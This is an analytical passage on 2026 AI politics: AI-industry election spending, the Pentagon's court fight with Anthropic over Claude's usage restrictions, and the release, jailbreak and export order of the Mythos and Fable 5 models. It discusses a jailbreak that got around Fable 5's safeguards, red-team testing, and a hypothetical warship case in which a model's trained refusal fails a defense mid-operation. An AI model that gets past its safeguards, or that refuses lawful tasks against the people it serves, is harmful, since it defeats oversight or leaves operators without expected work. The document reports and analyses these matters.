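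Democrats won the House and will control it from January 2027. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Democrats who promised to make AI a priority, including Senator Ed Markey, who predicted a flood of subpoenas. Control of the House lets Democrats hold hearings and demand documents, but legislation still has to pass the Senate and needs either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation can't pass the Senate without 60 votes. Opponents of regulation therefore need far fewer allies than supporters do, so Leading the Future could lose most of its contested races and still get much of what it wants.

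### Hiring officials and funding journalists

Anthropic annoyed White House staff in 2025 by hiring two former Biden officials, Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, and using a third, Ben Buchanan, as an adviser. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, reported the complaint but added that Anthropic also employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans. This weakens the partisan objection. A more general worry is that officials of either party who hope to work for an AI company may treat it gently while still in government. The worry is more serious in Kelly's case because she had led the government institute that tested frontier models, though nothing in Albergotti's account suggests that she favored Anthropic there.

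Trump appointed Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen to a White House advisory council on AI. Issue One objected that they would shape policy on their own businesses while still running them.

Wilcox extended the complaint about Anthropic to the funding of journalism. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in the company, helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism through his philanthropy. Tarbell offers news organizations grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more and has placed fellows at outlets including the Guardian. Wilcox rightly argued that readers should know who pays for coverage of the industry. But the money comes from an investor, not from Anthropic, and Wilcox names no article that a donor influenced. Tarbell's stated policy gives funders no say in the reporting. That policy can keep donors from changing a story, but their money still influences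 which subjects get reporters.

Critics have made more specific accusations against the other side. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), citing a WIRED investigation, accused Build American AI of using vendors to place undisclosed advertisements with social media influencers. itbb's *The Influence Machine* described a news site that sent AI-generated interview requests under fake bylines, and reported tracing the site to consultants connected with Leading the Future. In May, the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the complaint alleged that Think Big and American Mission had each sent more than 90% of their spending through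 two Delaware companies, hiding who made their ads. These accusations come from opponents, but if they are accurate, the concealment is worse than anything Wilcox describes, because readers can at least look up who funds Tarbell.

### What the money does to a warning

Anthropic's donations are weak evidence that it believes its warnings. Half of $80 million is $40 million, which is a lot in a congressional election but about 0.004% of the value of a company worth close to $1 trillion. A company that wanted regulation only to hold back its rivals might also spend that much.

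Anthropic's choice of candidates to support is somewhat better evidence. Public First helped elect Wiener, whose first bill Anthropic had tried to soften. A company looking for obedient politicians would probably have picked someone else. But Wiener may now be more willing to listen when Anthropic asks for changes, and other members may find it harder to treat the company as a neutral expert after it helped pay for some of their colleagues' campaigns.

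OpenAI's president, Brockman, gave $25 million to a network that spent $8 million to defeat the author of the RAISE Act, while OpenAI had publicly welcomed the final version of that law. He gave the money as an individual, and he is entitled to disagree with his employer. But because of his role, officials who heard OpenAI ask for mandatory rules in September had good reason to wonder which position it would defend in private. He cancelled the second gift, which reduces the contradiction, though pressure from employees may explain this better than a change of mind.

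Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) criticizes both networks. It argues that when a few companies and investors pay for the debate, their preferences crowd out the public's concerns about jobs, privacy and the environment. The networks disagreed on an important question, whether states should be free to regulate AI. But both promoted AI and drew most of their money from people in technology, so voters who wanted much less AI had no comparably rich group on their side.

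Wiener and Rutinel supported AI regulation before Public First spent anything on them, so their votes in Congress will provide little evidence of whether its money had an effect. Leading the Future backed many candidates with almost no record on AI. If those candidates later oppose AI rules more often than similar members it did not back, that would be better evidence of an effect.

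## February to December 2026: the Pentagon, Anthropic and the right to refuse uses

In February 2026, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The refusal put far more of Anthropic's money at risk than the $20 million gift to Public First Action it announced the same month.

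The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the most detailed public account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave military users looser terms than ordinary customers, allowing the military to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Those terms had always ruled out the two disputed uses, and the Pentagon had not treated this as a security risk.

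### How a contract negotiation became a ban

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but two. From December to March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language about those two.

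Amodei objected to surveillance and autonomous weapons for different reasons. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. Better models would weaken his objection to weapons but strengthen his main objection to surveillance, because they would make surveillance more effective.

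On 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

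Lin found these threats inconsistent, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. The threats are not quite contradictory, because a military that depends on a supplier has more to fear if that supplier proves unreliable. But Hegseth had just said he had plenty of alternatives, which undermines that argument.

More than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies like the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth then directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Federal Housing Finance Agency cut off Claude within days.

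The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards. Michael completed a four-page memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a leaked memo that Lin quotes, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement was "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, so the memo is poor evidence of what the agreement contained.

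Hegseth's January order required the lawful-use clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI and other suppliers would have had to accept it unless the department made an exception. A supplier could accept the clause and still have safety software that blocks some requests. Some employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

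### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had used two supply chain laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. It challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a 2010 law about military national security systems, before Lin in California. It challenged the other, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit.

The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or "otherwise subvert" it. The 2018 act is broader because it applies to "any person", as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains, and its similar list of harmful acts also includes extracting data and ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". A judge could therefore find that Anthropic was a person manipulating a product even though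 it was not an adversary subverting a system.

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. But on 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, because it gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that, as a result, defense contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and other agencies could keep working with Anthropic.

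The final rulings left much the same division in place:

| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February, and the designation under the 2010 law | The designation under the 2018 act |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because the law concerns covert, hostile acts | Yes, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks |
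| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
| Procedural errors | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
| Outcome | Anthropic won, except on presidential power | The Pentagon won, 2 to 1 |

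### Judge Lin's reasons

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for measures that would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures without the speech. Michael's memo helped Anthropic with the first part because it said that the risk had increased when the company began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

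The government answered that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have been enough for the designation. Lin replied that the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She added that the government now claimed to fear tampering regardless of what the contract said, so signing would not have prevented the designation.

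That last argument is weak. The government's lawyers may have said this in court months later, but in February Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic only if it refused his terms, so signing would probably have prevented the designation. Trump also complained that Anthropic was trying to make the military obey its "Terms of Service", which is an objection to the contract rather than to Anthropic's speech. Lin interpreted Trump's accusation of "strong-arm" tactics as referring to public pressure, but it could also refer to the contract.

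Her conclusion is more convincing for the broader measures. Anthropic's refusal can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it does not explain why a housing agency had to stop too, or why a defense contractor could not use Claude for unrelated work. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

The Pentagon's security argument also changed under scrutiny. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot see, change or shut off a model once the military has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before it is deployed. Michael repeated his warning in a declaration on 17 March, but a week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. Lin held that Anthropic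 could easily have corrected the misunderstanding if the Pentagon had given it the chance.

The Pentagon had also skipped some of the law's safeguards. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to congressional committees contained no such discussion. One obvious option was to stop using Claude, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do. The department's rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time.

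Anthropic lost its claim that the president had no power to order all agencies to stop using its products. Lin found that the company had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's reasons

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, decided the second case largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates how Claude functions by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), he had no reason to doubt that Anthropic did so "with noble intentions", but the act did not require a bad motive.

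The act's wording gives this reading some support. Congress wrote "any person" where the earlier law had "adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list. There is also a practical reason to ignore motive, since a maker's good intentions can still cause a defense system to fail.

But the majority's definition of "manipulate" is very broad. According to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Almost any software company does that to its own product. OpenAI's safety layer might also count as manipulation if it blocks requests. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated the threats it had in mind.

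The act also requires the secretary to find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. These requirements could protect most companies, but less so if courts defer to the secretary's findings and excuse his procedural errors.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wanted to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's ruling, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

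The two courts also described Claude differently. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as saying that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defense system using Claude might "fail to engage". Lin found that the restrictions on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The refusals described in her order occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But she did not find that the military version would never refuse a request, and training could lead it to refuse even if Anthropic had not intended the training as a way to enforce the contract.

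The different wording of the two laws can explain why the courts disagreed about the designations, but not why they disagreed about the Constitution. They may have disagreed about the Constitution partly because Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' private business, which look more like punishment than the designation does.

The disagreement over due process is harder to explain. Lin relied on *Hesai*, an August decision in which the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon must notify a company before labeling it a Chinese military company, unless it shows a particular need for urgency. Five weeks later, the D.C. Circuit allowed the Pentagon to notify an American company afterwards. Hegseth had formally found that the matter was urgent, but he had also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

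### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The government holds that elected leaders, and the officers who answer to them, should decide which lawful weapons and methods the military uses. Voters can replace a president and Congress can prohibit autonomous weapons, but neither can remove Amodei. The "all lawful uses" term also leaves legal limits in place. If every supplier added its own limits, officers would have to know the terms of many contracts before they could safely rely on their equipment. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of critical technology after agreeing to provide it.

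Anthropic argues that choosing what to sell is different from commanding the military. Drug companies, for example, have refused to supply their products for executions without claiming a veto over criminal justice. A supplier may also know better than its customer when a product is likely to fail. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said that he based his proposals on knowledge of how Claude behaves. A promise to obey the law offers less protection when the law has not caught up with the technology, as he argued about surveillance. It also offers less protection when the officials who want to use a technology are the first to judge whether the use is legal.

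Both arguments depend partly on how many companies can do the job. If there are several, one company's refusal does the military little harm, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that there were many others. But a sole supplier's refusal may in effect set military policy, and the government then has a better case for compelling it to sell.

### A restriction that appears during an operation

Suppose a warship uses Claude to help identify incoming missiles, and so many arrive that the crew cannot approve each shot. The captain switches to automatic firing, which Anthropic's terms forbid. If the restriction is only in the contract, the system keeps working and any dispute over the breach can be settled later. If Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse, the defenses may fail and sailors may die. If the captain has to call Anthropic for permission, the answer may come too late.

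Michael said that Anthropic proposed something like this last arrangement at a meeting on 4 December, where its leaders allegedly said that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Allowing exceptions would have been more permissive than a flat ban, but a commander could not plan a missile defense that depended on calling a supplier for permission.

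A ship's captain should be able to defend the ship, and a company should not be able to stop a weapon in the middle of a battle. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to demand that suppliers disclose restrictions before deployment, to test for them, and to reject a model that might refuse. It also has reason to keep contractors from putting such a model into weapons.

The warship example is a weak reason to demand an "all lawful uses" clause, because signing the clause would not change the model. Any company's language model might refuse a request that nobody thought to test, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Claude could also make the opposite mistake and treat a passenger plane as a missile, which is the kind of error Anthropic's restriction was meant to prevent. The example also does not justify banning Claude from civilian agencies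 or from contractors' unrelated business.

In the closest real case, Michael said that an Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an operation, and had questioned that use. According to RedState, media reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. It isn't clear whether the executive was worried about law, ethics or Claude's abilities. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and nothing in the record suggests that the company tried to stop the operation. The D.C. Circuit nonetheless thought the dispute gave the Pentagon reason to doubt whether Claude would perform as expected. Uncertainty about what a contract permits could make a commander hesitate even if the software works, but the parties could reduce that uncertainty with a clearer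 contract.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It had an incentive to estimate high because it was asking a court for protection. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but Lin had blocked most of the measures by then.

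Even if the estimate is too high, the refusal is much better evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's election spending. Hegseth had described the penalties three days before the deadline, so Anthropic knew it was risking more than its $200 million agreement. The refusal also put no burden on competitors, and at least one gained business from it, so the theory of regulatory capture can't easily explain it. But the refusal is evidence of what Anthropic believed about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and only indirectly of whether it believed its warnings about biological weapons or loss of control.

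### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the act's notice requirements, that the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority had ignored evidence of retaliation. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reported the company's warning that American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

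Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Before the September ruling, 149 former judges, former secretaries of the armed services, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations had also supported Anthropic. Thayer filed the only brief supporting the Pentagon on the docket at that stage. The trade associations had an interest in the outcome, since their members could face similar treatment. The former service secretaries' support is more informative, because they had been responsible for forces that need dependable weapons.

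In November, a Trump-aligned think tank urged the court to refuse a rehearing, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Those statements create a difficulty for Anthropic, because a company that says nobody fully understands its models can't promise the Pentagon that they will always behave as expected. But the same uncertainty supports Anthropic's claim that Claude should not fire weapons without a human decision. The warnings may justify strict government oversight of frontier models, but they are not evidence that Anthropic would sabotage one.

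The government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing in a filing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). But the case seems to matter beyond Anthropic, because the leading AI developers all train their products to refuse some instructions, and the Pentagon plans to buy from several of them.

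Two days later, while Anthropic's petition was still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings favoring the executive branch. Three successful rehearing requests are weak grounds for a forecast without a count of the requests the court refused.

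## April to September 2026: a restricted model, government tests and an export order

In April 2026, while its lawsuits against the Pentagon were under way, Anthropic issued a warning that governments could test. It considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking to sell to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, claimed that AI models could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected these abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

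Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them. By early June, about 200 firms had access (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

This warning was much easier to check than Amodei's 2023 testimony about biological weapons, because Anthropic described three examples of flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The third was a chain of flaws in Linux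 that gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and check whether the text has changed since April. This prevents Anthropic from inventing a discovery and backdating it, though the company could still withhold an embarrassing document.

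### Whether Anthropic was exaggerating

Skeptics suspected hype, as they had with GPT-2. By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave up sales to the public, but it still planned to charge its partners $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote (a token is a word or part of one). It also offered up to $100 million in free use, valued at its own prices, so the offer cost Anthropic less than that. A list of famous companies that need the model to protect themselves is also good advertising. The restriction is therefore only moderate evidence that Anthropic believed its warning, though it is stronger evidence than OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2, because OpenAI had no sales to lose at the time.

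In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on whether the warning was true. Epoch distinguished between finding a flaw and exploiting it, both of which an attacker needs to do. Exploiting a flaw means writing code that uses it to crash or take control of a program.

Epoch combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch concluded that the improvement in exploitation was real and large.

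Its conclusion about finding flaws was less certain. At 21 organizations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But these organizations were also searching much harder, partly with Anthropic's free credits, so older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is limited evidence that those models could have found the flaws themselves, because recognizing a known flaw is presumably easier than finding it in a huge program.

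The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, reported that Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Mozilla, however, considered the model as good as elite human researchers. The two reports are compatible, because earlier AI tools had already searched curl and may have left little to find. The evidence for Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was dangerous is stronger than the evidence that only Mythos Preview could have found those thousands of flaws.

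### What the British tests found

UK AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and could compare it with earlier models because it had tested AI hacking abilities since 2023. The law firm Stephenson Harwood described AISI's task as finding out whether the model was a real step change, leaving Anthropic's motives aside.

The most realistic test in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model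 could solve before April 2025.

In May the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version was the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an attack on industrial equipment.

| Model | The Last Ones, full completions | Cooling Tower, full completions |
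|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None |
| Mythos Preview, tested in April | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts is such a small sample that a gap at least as wide as the one between 3 and 6 would appear by chance about 37% of the time if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. The completion of Cooling Tower and the benchmarks Epoch collected make it likely that the newer version was better, but the simulations don't establish by how much. Epoch also identified the newer version as the one Anthropic's partners had been using since 7 April. The British government's first published result therefore understated the abilities of the model that private companies already had.

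The simulations also leave out much of what makes hacking difficult. The attacker starts inside the network, nobody defends it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The finding is still worrying, because many hospitals and town councils probably have weak defenses. An attempt that used the full budget of 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at the prices Anthropic charges its partners. That may be no cheaper than 20 hours of an expert's time, but experts are scarce, and one person could run many copies of a model at once.

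The programmer Willison (2026), in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, pointed out on 30 April that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos and already available to anyone. No cyber catastrophe followed its release. The comparison was fair for the version of Mythos that UK AISI had tested by then, but less so for the stronger version that Anthropic was restricting. It still suggests that the restriction gave defenders weeks or months rather than years.

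### Officials' reactions and who controls the tests

Mythos Preview drew attention from Wall Street and government officials throughout April, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The Treasury, the Commerce Department, the National Cyber Director's office and national security agencies worked with Anthropic that spring as the administration prepared its June executive order on AI security. At the end of June, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The comparison fits the secrecy around the models and the fear of rivals, but it doesn't fit Mythos Preview's main use, which was fixing software.

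These officials took seriously a danger that the White House had accused Anthropic of inventing a year earlier. Some of them were relying on what Anthropic told them, so their interest doesn't independently confirm the danger, and the British tests are better evidence.

But UK AISI could run those tests only because Anthropic let it. UK AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, as are CAISI's, so the developer decides whether the testers see a model, which version they see and when. The June executive order did not change that.

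British and American findings reached the public differently, at least for these models. UK AISI published its methods, its scores and a list of their weaknesses under its own name. Anthropic announced CAISI's opinion of the company's next model, reporting that CAISI's researchers had tested the model's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The announcement gave no figures from CAISI's tests, and a favorable verdict is weaker evidence when the company being judged announces it.

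### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that passed requests about hacking or biology to an older model. Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In the weeks before the release, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. At the launch, Anthropic warned that narrower jailbreaks probably existed.

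At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Fortune (2026) reported that night that the Commerce Department had used its national security powers over exports. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law can treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

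The order would have allowed Americans to keep using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The trigger was a report from Amazon, an Anthropic partner that also sold access to Claude. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government said the method gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) said the White House was worried about Chinese access.

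Anthropic disputed how much the method achieved. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and had written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic had not mentioned that code in its statement of 12 June. But it reported that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so Amazon and the government could repeat the comparison, and a false claim would have been risky while it was negotiating with both.

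### Eighteen days of talks

Co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei kept his distance. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this helped reduce friction.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for about 100 approved American companies and agencies. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, despite having fewer safeguards, because officials knew who would be using it. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet approved Fable 5's return, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026).

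Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for forbidden requests. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In his letter, as quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan reported that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

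Anthropic described its side of the bargain in more detail. It would:

- give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them;
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the repairs;
- set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government tests;
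- help write a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

The list includes no promise to hold a model back if the testers object, and it leaves open whether they may publish their findings. But Lutnick mentioned "releases" in his letter, and his department had just taken a model off the market, so Anthropic would find it hard to refuse an official who asked it to delay its next model.

Anthropic also began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would have scored low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have prevented much of the argument between the two sides, but the companies drafting this one would all benefit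 from a lenient standard.

### The case for the order

Officials had good reason to be alarmed. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and one of the company's partners had found a weakness in them within days. On that Friday evening, nobody in government could be sure how serious the weakness was. Two weeks without a new product is a minor loss if the alternative might be a wave of attacks on hospitals. Anthropic had also asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, so it could hardly object in principle when a government blocked one.

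Anthropic objected to how the government acted. It wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". At first it received only spoken evidence of the problem, and a company cannot quickly fix a fault it has not been shown. The government had also taken part in testing before the launch, when Anthropic openly said that narrow jailbreaks would be found. If officials considered any jailbreak unacceptable, they could have told the company before 9 June.

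An export control was also poorly suited to the danger. It would have left the model available to American criminals while denying it to Anthropic's own foreign engineers. It made more sense against Chinese intelligence, but if weaker models, including one made in China, could do the same work, it offered little protection there either. The best defense of the order is that officials acted under uncertainty and reversed themselves once they knew more. That justifies a short pause better than 18 days, since comparing the model with others should not have taken that long.

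### Whether it was punishment

Some observers suspected that security was a pretext. Combs (2026) raised the possibility three days after the order in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* By then the administration and Anthropic had been fighting over the Pentagon's demands in what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called a "bitter four-month standoff". In August Judge Lin found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech in that dispute. The talks also went better without Amodei, which is suspicious because his absence did nothing to make Fable 5 safer.

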